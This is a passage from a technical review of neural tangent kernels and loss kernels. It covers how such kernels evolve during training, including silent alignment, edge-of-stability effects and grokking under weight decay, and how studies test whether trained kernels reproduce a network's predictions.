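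The eigenvalues of H are also less informative about learned features than they may appear, because at the output they mostly reflect how the model spreads probability over tokens in that context. Picozzi predicted them by standardising the unembedding vectors, then multiplying each token's probability by the squared distance of its vector from the average vector. Between the 8th and 32nd eigenvalues, the predictions were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the computed values. The smallest eigenvalues are the least certain, because Picozzi kept only the 512 most likely tokens, which held about 90% of the probability on average.

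### Similarity from random changes to the parameters

Fisher information can also compare inputs, as the Fisher kernel does. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, start from a more general definition that does not mention gradients. They perturb the trained parameters w* many times at random, record the loss ℓ on every input each time, and define

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)],

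where the covariance is over the random parameters w. Two inputs are similar if the same perturbations tend to hurt both. The perturbations come from a distribution that favours a low training loss L and stays near w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−½γ‖w − w*‖²).

Larger β keeps the loss lower, and larger γ keeps the parameters closer to w*. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise, draws the samples.

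For small perturbations this is a gradient kernel. Write w = w* + δ, and let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on z at w*. To first order, ℓ(z; w) = ℓ(z; w*) + g(z)·δ. The constant does not affect the covariance, which leaves

K(z, z′) ≈ g(z)ᵀ Σ g(z′),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of δ. If all parameters vary independently by the same amount, this is proportional to the plain inner product of loss gradients. If the training loss is approximately quadratic around a minimum at w*, with second-derivative matrix Λ, then Σ = (βΛ + γI)⁻¹. Replacing Λ by the Fisher matrix F gives

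K(z, z′) ≈ (1/β) g(z)ᵀ (F + (γ/β)I)⁻¹ g(z′),

which is a damped Fisher kernel of loss gradients with damping γ/β.

The first-order form fails for inputs that the network fits perfectly, because their loss gradients are zero. The covariance itself does not vanish, because any perturbation can only raise their loss. For squared error and normally distributed δ, the leading term becomes

K(z, z′) ≈ ½ (∇f(z)ᵀ Σ ∇f(z′))²,

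which is half the square of a gradient kernel on the outputs. Squaring removes the sign, so two inputs with opposite output gradients count as similar. It also weakens moderate similarities. In the trained three-parameter network, with equal independent perturbations, the similarity between the two inputs falls from 0.32 to 0.10.

Adam and colleagues first tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. They proved that if two tasks use entirely separate parameters, the covariance between their inputs is zero. The measured covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger, and a map of the inputs showed a cluster for each task. These results agree with the theory but do not prove that the network uses separate mechanisms. The two tasks had separate vocabularies, and therefore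 separate embedding parameters, which probably accounts for some of the separation.

Their larger test used Inception-v1, an image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. An image's nearest neighbours under the kernel were more likely than chance to belong to related categories in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, even after they excluded neighbours with the same label. The kernel had almost no structure at initialisation. Animals separated from objects early in training, and groups such as dogs formed later. The choice of γ partly determines what kind of similarity an analyst finds, since neighbours shared colours under weak restraint and categories under stronger restraint.

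They also trained the network with 1,000 mislabelled images, which it could fit only by memorising them. The variance of the loss on a mislabelled image, K(z, z), averaged 2.14, compared with 1.11 for the others, and ranking images by this variance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.958. This matches Merullo and colleagues' explanation for OLMo, that a memorised example is individually sensitive to parameter changes even though its directions look flat on average.

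Adam and colleagues stress that the kernel reveals "functional correlation, not causation". They perturb all the parameters together, so a high covariance does not identify a mechanism that two inputs share. Some of the correlations are plainly artefacts. Noise in the unembedding weights moves the losses of all images with the same label up or down together, and ten sampling steps on an untrained network were enough to recover the labels perfectly. The method builds the labels into the similarity, as gradients of the correct-class logit do, so Adam and colleagues excluded neighbours with the same label from their maps.

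Neither of these tests used a language model, but *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computes a related covariance in language models for each predicted token and each model component. Sampling is the main difficulty at that scale. When Ji and colleagues ran the same kind of sampler on Pythia-1B with standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The covariances then describe a badly damaged model, and the first-order formula no longer applies. A restraint strong enough to preserve the predictions left the training loss with almost no influence on the samples. In that case Σ is I/γ, and to first order the kernel is the inner product of loss gradients divided by γ, which requires no sampling.

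An analyst should check the perturbed models before computing a language model's loss kernel. Ji and colleagues accepted only perturbations that changed the predictions by a KL divergence of at most 0.02, changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, and moved no weight tensor by more than half its typical size.

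## Following the kernel through training

Computing the eNTK on the same inputs at each saved checkpoint shows when the network acquired its modes and whether the kernel was still changing when training stopped, which the modes of the finished network do not show. The changes between checkpoints also give clues about why the trained kernel differs from the initial one.

### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the relative change,

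‖K_t − K₀‖_F / ‖K₀‖_F,

where K₀ is the initial kernel, K_t is the kernel at time t, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the three-parameter network, the eigenvalues grew from 0.02 and 0.01 to 10 and 5, and the relative change is about 499. Most of this is growth. Multiplying the initial kernel by 500 would give the same number without changing a single mode.

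The kernel distance ignores overall size:

D(K, K′) = 1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖_F ‖K′‖_F),

where ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 0 if the kernels differ only in scale, and it never exceeds 1. For the initial and trained kernels of the three-parameter network it is only 0.2, although the top mode turned by 90 degrees. The distance compares whole matrices, and both of these contain a large multiple of the identity matrix, which has no direction to turn.

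Unlike the two numbers above, kernel-target alignment, yᵀKy / (‖y‖²‖K‖_F), shows whether the kernel moved in a useful direction, towards the labels. In the three-parameter network, the targets lie along a single mode. Before training, that mode has eigenvalue 0.01 and the other has 0.02, so the alignment is 0.01/√(0.01² + 0.02²) = 0.447. After training, the eigenvalues are 10 and 5, so the alignment is 10/√(10² + 5²) = 0.894.

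*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) also measures the alignment of individual modes with the labels, (vⱼ·y)²/‖y‖². These shares add up to 1 over all the modes. In the example, the top mode's share rises from 0 to 1. The alignment of the whole kernel is the average eigenvalue, weighted by these shares, divided by ‖K‖_F. It can therefore rise because modes turn towards the labels or because modes that already match the labels gain larger eigenvalues, and the shares help to distinguish the two.

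Alignment values need a baseline, since even a kernel that treats every input alike can have high alignment. A kernel whose entries are all 1 has an alignment of 0.98 with the targets 3 and 4, higher than the trained network's, because both targets are close to their mean. Centring the labels and the kernel avoids this, as does using equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels. Alignment also depends on the number of inputs. A kernel with N equal eigenvalues has alignment 1/√N, which is 0.71 for two inputs and 0.03 for 1,000. Alignments are comparable only if they are computed on the same inputs and labels.

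### How far kernels move, and when

Theory predicts that, at a fixed depth, the kernel's change during training shrinks in proportion to 1/width. The change also depends on depth and the scale of the initial weights. In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) drew the initial weights of fully connected networks of width 256 with variance σ²/width, and varied σ² and the depth. They trained the networks on 128 handwritten digits and measured the relative change in the kernel.

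The effect of σ² comes from backpropagation. Each layer multiplies the variance of the backpropagated signal by σ² times the average squared slope of the nonlinearity. For ReLU, the slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the factor is σ²/2. Over 20 layers, σ² = 3 multiplies the variance by about 3,300, and σ² = 1 divides it by about a million. Researchers call the regime with exploding gradients chaotic, the one with vanishing gradients ordered, and the border between them the edge of chaos.

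In the chaotic regime, the kernel changed a great deal during training, and more in deeper networks. In the ordered regime, it changed little at any depth. Near the border, it changed more than in the ordered regime, but by much less than its own size. A small change in the kernel is evidence of lazy training only if the network also learns, and most of the 20-layer networks in the ordered regime never reached a low training loss. Plotting the loss next to the kernel's change therefore helps in interpreting these results.

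Seleznova and Kutyniok also computed the initial kernel for 200 random draws of the weights. In the chaotic regime, its variance relative to its squared mean grew exponentially with the ratio of depth to width, and for deep networks the standard deviation exceeded the mean. A single initial kernel from such a network is a poor baseline for the trained kernel, so analysts should compute several. In the ordered regime, the kernel varies little between draws, so one can serve as the baseline.

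Much of the kernel's change can happen early in training. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, describe experiments by Fort and colleagues (2020) in which the kernel changed rapidly at first, after which a kernel method with a data-dependent kernel approximated the network's outputs well. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* reports two similar phases in the small networks, with hidden layers of 25 and 20 units, that physicists use to describe the proton. The kernel changed substantially and then became approximately constant. A few eigenvalues stayed far larger than the rest throughout, but some that started near zero grew, so the network became able to learn along directions that were almost inaccessible at the start. Once the kernel is approximately constant, the fixed-kernel formula describes the rest of training,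 with the outputs at that point as the starting outputs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, prove that the kernel of a one-layer attention network converges to a fixed kernel as training time goes to infinity. This limit doesn't show how early the kernel settles, so that has to be measured for each network.

### Silent alignment

Atanasov and colleagues analysed a case where the early phase can be derived analytically. The kernel aligns with the task while it is still very small and the loss has barely changed, and afterwards only its scale grows. They call this silent alignment.

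Their simplest example is a two-layer linear network f(x) = aᵀWx, where W holds the input weights and a is the vector of output weights. The targets are s β·x, where β is a unit vector and s sets their size. The inputs are whitened, meaning that they vary equally in all directions. Under gradient flow,

da/dt = W(sβ − Wᵀa) and dW/dt = a(sβ − Wᵀa)ᵀ.

If the weights start small, the product Wᵀa is negligible next to sβ at first, which leaves

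da/dt ≈ sWβ and dW/dt ≈ saβᵀ.

Let b = Wβ be the hidden units' response to an input along β. Then da/dt ≈ sb and db/dt ≈ sa, so a + b grows as exp(st) and a − b shrinks as exp(−st). After a few multiples of 1/s, a and b are nearly equal. The response to inputs perpendicular to β still has its tiny starting size, so W ≈ aβᵀ. The kernel of this network is xᵀWᵀWx′ + ‖a‖² x·x′, which becomes

K(x, x′) ≈ ‖a‖² [(β·x)(β·x′) + x·x′].

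From here on the bracket is constant and only ‖a‖² grows. The kernel is twice as large along β as in any other direction.

The loss starts to fall later. If the initial weights have size σ, the output along β starts at about σ² and grows as exp(2st), so it reaches s at time about ln(s/σ²)/(2s). Making the initial weights ten times smaller delays the fit by 2.3/s but does not delay the alignment, so the two phases separate when the initial weights are small enough.

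The three-parameter network is the same model with one hidden unit and s = 5. The table follows it under gradient flow.

| Time | Squared error remaining | Kernel-target alignment | ‖K‖_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.45 | 0.022 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| End | 0% | 0.89 | 11.2 |

By time 0.3 the alignment has covered four fifths of the distance to its final value, while the error has fallen by 2%.

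Silent alignment also explains how a network can learn features and still end up as a kernel method. Suppose that after the early phase K_t = g(t)K∞, where K∞ is the trained kernel and g(t) is a scalar that grows during training. Replacing t with the integral of g(t) as the time variable gives a flow equation with the constant kernel K∞, so the final function is kernel regression with K∞. The early phase barely affects this result because the outputs hardly change during it.

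Atanasov and colleagues saw the same sequence in nonlinear networks. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1, the alignment settled at around time 50, while the loss and the size of the kernel began to change at around 300. In a wide residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images, the kernel started growing only after the alignment had finished. They say there is a general reason to expect this when the initial weights have a small scale σ. In a network with L layers, the gradients' relative rate of change exceeds that of the loss by a factor of order σ⁻ᴸ. This difference in rates is necessary for silent alignment but not sufficient, since the gradients must also stop changing direction before the loss falls.

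The main limitation of this result is that ordinary images are not whitened. If the inputs have covariance Σ, the early kernel turns towards Σβ instead of β. For example, if β is (1, 1)/√2 and the inputs have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, Σβ points 31 degrees away from β. The kernel then has to turn towards β while the loss is falling. When Atanasov and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with different degrees of whitening, less whitening slowed alignment and made the trained kernel a worse description of the network.

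Networks with several outputs have a similar problem. If a task has a strong component of size s₁ and a weak one of size s₂, the weak one has to align, which takes time of about 1/s₂, before the network fits the strong one. When s₁ is ten times s₂, the logarithm in the fitting time must be much larger than 10, so the initial weights must be extremely small. In deeper linear networks, shrinking the weights delays alignment and fitting by the same factor, although alignment still came first in simulations. Depth also strengthens the final effect, making the kernel of an L-layer network L times as large along β as in other directions.

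### Alignment while the loss falls

So without whitening, the kernel should keep rotating while the network fits the data. Atanasov and colleagues cite Baratin and colleagues (2021) and Shan and Bordelon (2021) among the studies that found the kernel's eigenvectors aligning with the labels throughout training. Jiang and colleagues cite Shan and Bordelon for a general rise in kernel-target alignment.

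The equation behind this resembles the one for the outputs. With r = f − y for the error, as *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* sets out,

dK_ij/dt = −Σ_k K⁽²⁾_ijk r_k, where K⁽²⁾_ijk = ∇K_ij · ∇f_k.

An error on input k moves the parameters along the gradient of f_k, and that movement changes every entry of the kernel. In the three-parameter network the sum is simple:

dK/dt = −2(f·r)I − (rfᵀ + frᵀ).

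Once the outputs f point towards the targets, the remaining error points the opposite way. Both terms then make the kernel grow, twice as fast along the targets as in the other direction. A larger eigenvalue along the targets speeds up the fit, which in turn increases the eigenvalue further. The general equation doesn't guarantee this feedback, because the sign of the change depends on K⁽²⁾ and therefore on the network's state. Once the error is zero, the kernel stops changing.

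### Large learning rates

The derivations so far assume infinitely small steps. With finite steps, the learning rate affects which modes dominate. If the kernel were fixed, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η would multiply the error along a mode by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the mode's eigenvalue in the units of the loss. The error would grow if λ exceeded 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, and an eigenvalue of 21 would flip the sign of the error and make it 10% larger at every step.

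The largest eigenvalue of the loss's second derivatives, known as the sharpness, tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Cohen and colleagues (2021) called this the edge of stability. For squared error, the sharpness is roughly proportional to the kernel's largest eigenvalue.

Jiang and colleagues trained networks from the same starting weights with different learning rates until they reached about the same loss. The networks included a four-layer network and a small vision Transformer, which classified about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images into two classes. Larger learning rates gave trained kernels with higher kernel-target alignment, and the labels lay more along the leading modes. The change happened mostly in bursts, while the sharpness was falling back from its limit. Adding up their measurements over a stretch of training for each network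 gives:

| Network | Change in alignment while sharpness fell | Change while sharpness rose |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | +0.057 in 12 steps | −0.015 in 36 steps |
| Vision Transformer | +0.021 in 55 steps | −0.010 in 240 steps |

They explain the effect with a two-layer linear network, and the three-parameter network shows the key step. Under gradient flow, a² − ‖u‖² never changes. A finite step changes it by

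η²[(u·r)² − a²‖r‖²].

If the error r oscillates at right angles to u, this is negative, so the input weights u grow relative to the output weight a. The kernel is a²I + uuᵀ and u points along the targets, so the kernel becomes larger in the target direction relative to the others. If ‖u‖²/a² rose from 1 to 3 while the outputs stayed the same, the eigenvalues would change from 10 and 5 to 11.5 and 2.9, and the alignment would rise from 0.89 to 0.97. In the theory of Jiang and colleagues, the oscillation runs along the strongest direction in the data, which they assume to be nearly perpendicular to the targets. They prove that the ratio rises over a full period of falling sharpness. With the perfectly even inputs of the three-parameter network, the oscillation would run along the targets instead and the effect would disappear.

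One test of whether falling sharpness causes the alignment used a modified gradient flow that averages out the oscillations and keeps their effect as a penalty on sharpness. This flow reproduced the higher alignment at larger learning rates. When the penalty was switched off at three points during training, the alignment was lower afterwards than with the penalty on. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because the two flows differ only in the penalty.

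Two networks with the same architecture, data and loss can have different leading modes if they were trained with different learning rates. The top mode of the network with the larger learning rate may simply be a closer copy of the labels, which the analyst already has. Near the edge of stability, the alignment rises and falls with the sharpness, so it makes sense to average over several neighbouring checkpoints.

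### What the kernel does during grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data, so the kernel can be studied after the fit. Lin tracked the overlap between the leading modes and the known features of networks that learned addition modulo 29. In the small network, test accuracy jumped between epochs 75 and 100, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The second block's overlap with the waves in a + b rose smoothly until about the end of the jump, and fastest around epoch 75. In the one-layer transformer, test accuracy began rising around epoch 200, and the overlap between the unembedding's top five modes and the waves of the sum rose fastest at about the same time.

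The kernel changed gradually, while accuracy changed suddenly. Lin suggests monitoring such overlaps to find out when a network acquires a feature. In these runs the kernel changed fastest as accuracy began to jump, so any early warning would have to come from the slower rise before then. The method also requires knowing which feature to look for.

Why would the kernel go on changing after the network has fitted its training data? *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* gives an answer based on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. With decay strength μ, the parameters and the error follow

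dw/dt = −Jᵀr − μw and dr/dt = −Kr − μJw.

The theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^D. The three-parameter network and a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms both have D = 2. Differentiating with respect to c gives Jw = Df, and since f = r + y,

dr/dt = −(K + DμI)r − Dμy.

If the kernel is fixed, the error along mode j settles at

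rⱼ = −[Dμ/(λⱼ + Dμ)] yⱼ,

where yⱼ is the targets' component along that mode. The fraction that remains is larger for weaker modes. With D = 2 and μ = 0.1, the network leaves 2% of the target component unfitted along a mode with eigenvalue 10, but 67% along a mode with eigenvalue 0.1. Training accuracy can still be perfect, because a correct classification only requires the right output to be the largest.

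This leftover error keeps changing the kernel. The paper follows a single mode along a direction that the task needs, such as a wave in a + b, and writes

dλ/dt ≈ −κr − 2μλ.

The number κ measures how much correcting the output along the mode also strengthens the mode. The error adjusts quickly to its settled value −2μy/(λ + 2μ), which leaves

dλ/dt ≈ 2μ [κy/(λ + 2μ) − λ].

The remaining error increases λ and weight decay reduces it. With κ = 1, μ = 0.15 and a starting value of 0.25, λ rises to 0.86 if y = 1 and falls to zero if y = 0. Training with weight decay therefore strengthens the modes that the task needs and removes those it does not.

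The factor 2μ in front sets the speed. The time available is the product of the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of training steps, so the delay before generalisation should scale as 1/(learning rate × weight decay). Accuracy can jump even though λ grows smoothly, because a test example changes from wrong to right when its correct output exceeds the others, and many examples may reach that point at about the same value of λ.

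The theory also predicts when grokking fails. If the product of learning rate and weight decay is too small, training ends before λ is large enough, and the network only memorises. If weight decay is too strong, λ settles below the level needed for generalisation, and at still stronger decay the network cannot even fit the training data. Very large learning rates make training unstable.

### Testing the theory on grids of networks

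The researchers tested these predictions on addition modulo 23. They trained 7,560 small ReLU networks, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays, for 24,000 steps each. They also trained 1,890 one-block Transformers for 60,000 steps each. Both grids contained the predicted regions of memorisation, grokking and failure. When weight decay was weak, the learning rate at the boundary between memorisation and grokking was roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay. Among the networks that grokked, the step at which test accuracy began to rise sharply was roughly proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay).

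For the Transformers, the median of learning rate × weight decay × steps to 80% test accuracy was 0.92. With a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, that is about 9,200 steps, and doubling either setting would halve that number. The derivation does not cover this agreement, because the Transformers are not homogeneous.

These results are better evidence for the scaling than for the mechanism. The researchers did not measure λ in the grids. They fitted the starting strength, the required strength and two other numbers to make the predicted boundary match the observed one. In the best fit, the required strength is only 0.03% above the starting strength, and the mode grows about 25 times more slowly than the equation predicts. They treat these as effective values that do not describe the kernel's actual growth, but the fit still suggests that the one-mode equation leaves out much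 of what happens.

In the ReLU network that learned addition modulo 97, the standing waves in the kernel kept getting stronger between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a deeper "teacher" network on the task and computed its kernel, averaged by answer. They then trained 40 pairs of smaller networks, identical within each pair except that one had to match the teacher's kernel during its first 3,000 steps. The networks that had to match the kernel reached 50% test accuracy after 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

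The intervention shows that changing the kernel early can make networks generalise sooner, even after they stop being trained to match the teacher. It does not show that leftover error causes the kernel to change in an ordinary run. The teacher's kernel also contains information about how the 97 answers are related, which gave the networks a hint about the solution. Comparing with a scrambled teacher kernel would show how much of the speed-up came from this hint.

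### Grokking without a changing kernel

Grokking time that scales as 1/(learning rate × weight decay) does not show whether a network is learning features, because models with fixed features can scale the same way. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* acknowledges this, citing two proofs from 2026. Xu and colleagues proved that ridge regression trained by gradient descent with weight decay can grok, and Kim derived the same scaling in linear models.

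A model with two weights shows why. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, let the true rule be y = x₁, and suppose that x₂ = 0 in every training example. Gradient descent quickly fits w₁. The training data give no gradient for w₂, so only weight decay shrinks it, by a factor of about exp(−learning rate × weight decay × steps). Until w₂ is small, the model is wrong on any new input with a sizeable x₂. If w₂ starts 100 times too large, the delay is about 4.6/(learning rate × weight decay) steps. The model's kernel is x·x′ throughout training.

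We therefore have to look at the kernel to distinguish the two explanations. There is some evidence that feature learning matters in neural networks. Kumar and colleagues (2024) could induce or remove grokking in polynomial regression, on MNIST and on modular addition by changing a parameter that controls how lazy training is. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2024) found that the leading modes of a network's kernel became predictive as the network began to generalise on a parity task, in which the answer depends on whether the number of ones among a few inputs is even.

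Kernel movement is not a reliable sign that generalisation has started. On image classification, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the kernel had already moved substantially before the delayed improvement on test data. The geometry of the network's internal representations changed more closely in step with the improvement. Kernel distance includes every change, even in modes unrelated to the task, so the kernel can move far early in training without the network learning anything useful. To find when a network learns a particular feature, an analyst should track the kernel's overlap with that feature rather than its total movement.

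## Testing whether the kernel reproduces the trained network

The changes in a kernel during training show that the network's gradients have adapted to the task, but not how much of the trained network's behaviour the trained kernel can account for. According to the empirical NTK hypothesis, it accounts for nearly all of it, so a simple predictor built on the trained kernel should give almost the same outputs as the network. To test this, an analyst fits a kernel predictor, such as kernel regression, to some labelled inputs and compares it with the network on others. Several groups have done this since 2020, and their results depend a great deal on what they compared.

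### Four comparisons

The easiest comparison is accuracy. If the kernel predictor classifies new inputs about as accurately as the network, then the trained kernel and the training labels contain enough information to do the task that well. The two may still make different predictions, since two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs. If their accuracies differ, their predictions must differ too. For example, classifiers with accuracies of 85% and 79% must disagree on at least 6% of inputs.

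Comparing individual predictions is stricter, but raw agreement is misleading because any two accurate classifiers agree on most inputs. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, compared pairs of networks by dividing their rate of disagreement by the rate one would expect if their errors were unrelated. For error rates p and p′ and C classes, the expected rate is

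p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) + pp′(C − 2)/(C − 1).

Two ten-class classifiers that are each 90% accurate would disagree on about 19% of inputs if their errors were unrelated. If a kernel predictor and a network with these accuracies disagree on 5% of inputs, dividing by 19% gives a score of 0.26, where 0 means complete agreement and 1 means unrelated errors. A low score justifies using the kernel predictor in place of the network's decisions on similar inputs. A second network, trained from another random seed, is a useful reference. If the kernel predictor agrees with the first network no better than the second network does, it has captured the task but nothing specific to the first network.

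*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* uses Kendall's τ to compare how the kernel predictor and the network rank inputs by the probability they give to the correct class. τ is the number of pairs of inputs that both models put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the network gives four inputs probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the kernel predictor gives them 0.8, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.2. The models order five of the six pairs the same way, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A value near 1 justifies using the kernel to study which inputs the network classifies with more or less confidence.

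But τ does not reflect how large the probabilities are. For example, in a two-class problem, the network might give the correct class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.55 on two inputs, while the kernel predictor gives it 0.45 and 0.4. Then τ is 1, although the network is right both times and the kernel predictor is wrong both times. The paper therefore also reports the difference in test accuracy and how often the two models make the same wrong prediction.

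The fourth comparison concerns how test error changes with the number of training examples, n. The error often falls roughly as n^−β. If predictors built on a kernel have the same exponent β as the network, the kernel accounts for how the network improves with more data. A kernel can do well on the other three comparisons at one dataset size and still fail this one.

### The circularity objection

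A network's training labels shape its trained kernel, so a predictor built on that kernel uses them twice, once through the kernel and once in fitting its weights. Good results on the training set therefore prove very little. Without a ridge they prove nothing, because any invertible kernel matrix reproduces its training labels exactly (KK⁻¹y = y). With a ridge, the label information in the kernel can still produce an excellent fit. Suppose a network has memorised random labels of +1 and −1 for 1,000 inputs, and the label vector is an eigenvector of its trained kernel matrix with eigenvalue 1,000. Regression with a ridge of 10 then predicts about 0.99 times each label, even though the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

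The three-parameter network f(x) = a(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂) shows why kernel regression should be compared with the trained network on new inputs. Suppose the network trains on the single input (1, 0) with target 3, starting at a = u₁ = 0.1 and u₂ = 1. Training leaves u₂ unchanged and ends with a = u₁ = 1.73. Kernel regression fits the training input exactly with either the initial or the trained kernel. On the new input (0, 1), the network outputs 1.73, while the trained kernel predicts 0.87 and the initial kernel predicts 15. The trained kernel is much closer, but its prediction is still only half the network's output.

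New test inputs are enough to check whether the trained kernel, together with the training labels, reproduces the network, but they don't show that a kernel method could have learned the task by itself, since most of the learning happened during gradient descent on the network. A network linearised around its final parameters also matches the trained network trivially, because with no linear correction it returns the trained network's output. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) point this out in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* and omit that output from their kernel predictors.

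A convincing study would combine several precautions:

- Start the kernel predictor from an output of zero.
- Fit it to fresh labelled examples that the network did not train on, or take the kernel from a network that trained on a different task.
- Choose the ridge or the stopping time on validation data, separately for each kernel, and report results on a third set.
- Run the same procedure with the initial kernel and with the activations of the last hidden layer.
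- Include tasks on which the network generalises badly. A kernel that reproduces the network should do badly on them too.

No study here takes all of these precautions, but each of them appears in at least one, apart from the separate validation set.

### Kernels from successive points in training

Fort and colleagues asked how long a network must train before its kernel becomes useful. They trained a small residual network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They stopped ordinary training at various epochs, linearised the network around its current parameters and trained the linearised network. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error of linearising at the start. Linearising between epochs 30 and 90 gave about the same error as training the full network for 200 epochs.

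Each linearised network starts from the outputs the full network had already reached, which explains part of this success. Fort and colleagues also stopped the linearised training when test error was lowest, which biases the reported error downward. The useful evidence is the improvement from linearised training after the switch.

In a more informative control, they also continued training a copy of the full network from the epoch at which they linearised it, using a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1. This copy did better than the linearised network only if the switch came in the first few epochs. After that, a fixed kernel described training at the lower rate well, but ordinary training with large steps still reached a lower error until the later epochs. Another result limits what the linearised network shows about the original. With a wider residual network, they put the weights from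 linearised training back into the original network, and its accuracy did not improve. The linearised network had found a good solution in a region of the parameter space where the linear approximation no longer held.

In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) trained convolutional and fully connected networks, each with about 100,000 parameters, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, handwritten 5s from 6s, and photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Long fitted a support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, using the kernel after 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 200 epochs, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

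For the fully connected networks on digits and the convolutional network on cats and dogs, the trained kernel gave much lower test error than the initial kernel, and most of the gain came in the first few epochs. The convolutional network's initial kernel was already fairly good on digits. For much of training, the support vector machine was much more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel, though the network eventually caught up. Long describes this as the network learning the kernel first and the classifier afterwards.

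Lyu and Li proved that for certain networks, under certain conditions, training to convergence gives the same classifier as a support vector machine on the trained kernel. This is a reason to expect the network and the kernel predictor to agree at the end of training. Long's results fit this, but not in every case. In a separate experiment on the digits 3 and 8, the support vector machine still had lower test error after the network had reached almost zero training error. The network had not found the widest margin, so its function differed from the kernel predictor's.

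As a control, Long trained a support vector machine on the activations of the last hidden layer alone. In most cases it was nearly as accurate as one using the full kernel, so matching the network's accuracy usually didn't require the gradients of the earlier layers. The main exception was the convolutional network on the digits 5 and 6, where the full kernel was clearly better. Long fitted the support vector machines to the same images that the networks had trained on and didn't measure agreement on individual images, so these results only support the claim that the kernel matches the network's accuracy.

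### Tasks where a linearised network does better

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found that whether a network outperforms its linearised version depends on the task, even though only the full network can change its kernel. They relabelled the CIFAR-10 images using a range of eigenmodes of the initial kernel. For each mode, they labelled an image +1 if its score on that mode was positive and −1 otherwise. They then trained a fully connected network, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and the larger ResNet18, along with versions of each linearised around its starting parameters.

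Modes with smaller eigenvalues were harder to learn for both the linearised and the full networks. The full networks needed more steps to learn these modes, and their weights moved further from their starting values. The linearised networks were considerably more accurate than the full networks. Full networks are usually more accurate on natural labels, but labels that come from the initial kernel's modes favour that kernel.

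The full networks could do better on two other kinds of task. In one, the inputs were random noise apart from a single direction that determined the label, and the convolutional networks easily beat their linearised versions. In the other, the models had to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. Some full networks had a large advantage, but mostly when they trained on many images. With few images, the weights moved little and the two kinds of model performed about equally.

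The initial kernel was therefore good at predicting which of two similar tasks would be harder for a network, but poor at predicting the network's accuracy on either. This is a weaker claim than any of the four comparisons supports, but it is enough for applications that only rank tasks by difficulty.

In the most useful experiment for the trained kernel, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the 400th mode. They then fitted two linear models, one with the initial kernel and one with the trained kernel, and included the trained network's own output in neither. The model with the trained kernel fitted the training labels much faster, as the circularity objection predicts. On new images, however, it was much less accurate than the model with the initial kernel and about as inaccurate as the network. Within a few epochs, the kernel had adapted to the training labels in a way that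 did not carry over to other images. The trained kernel therefore reproduced the network's failure here as well as its successes on other tasks, which is better evidence for the empirical NTK hypothesis than another case where both do well. The experiment also shows that fitting the training labels quickly doesn't mean a kernel will generalise well.

### How error falls with more data

Vyas and colleagues compared how networks and kernels improve with more data. The main task was to distinguish dogs from horses. They used several million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, because measuring a scaling exponent requires many examples. The network was convolutional, with 64 channels in its first layer. They trained the network and the kernel models with the same optimiser and settings, and scaled the weights so that all the models would become identical at infinite width.

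The exponents below determine how much extra data each predictor needs to halve its error, which is a factor of 2^(1/β).

| Predictor | Exponent β | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Initial kernel | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Trained kernel from 16,000 examples | 0.103 | 840 times |
| Trained kernel from 64,000 examples | 0.097 | 1,300 times |

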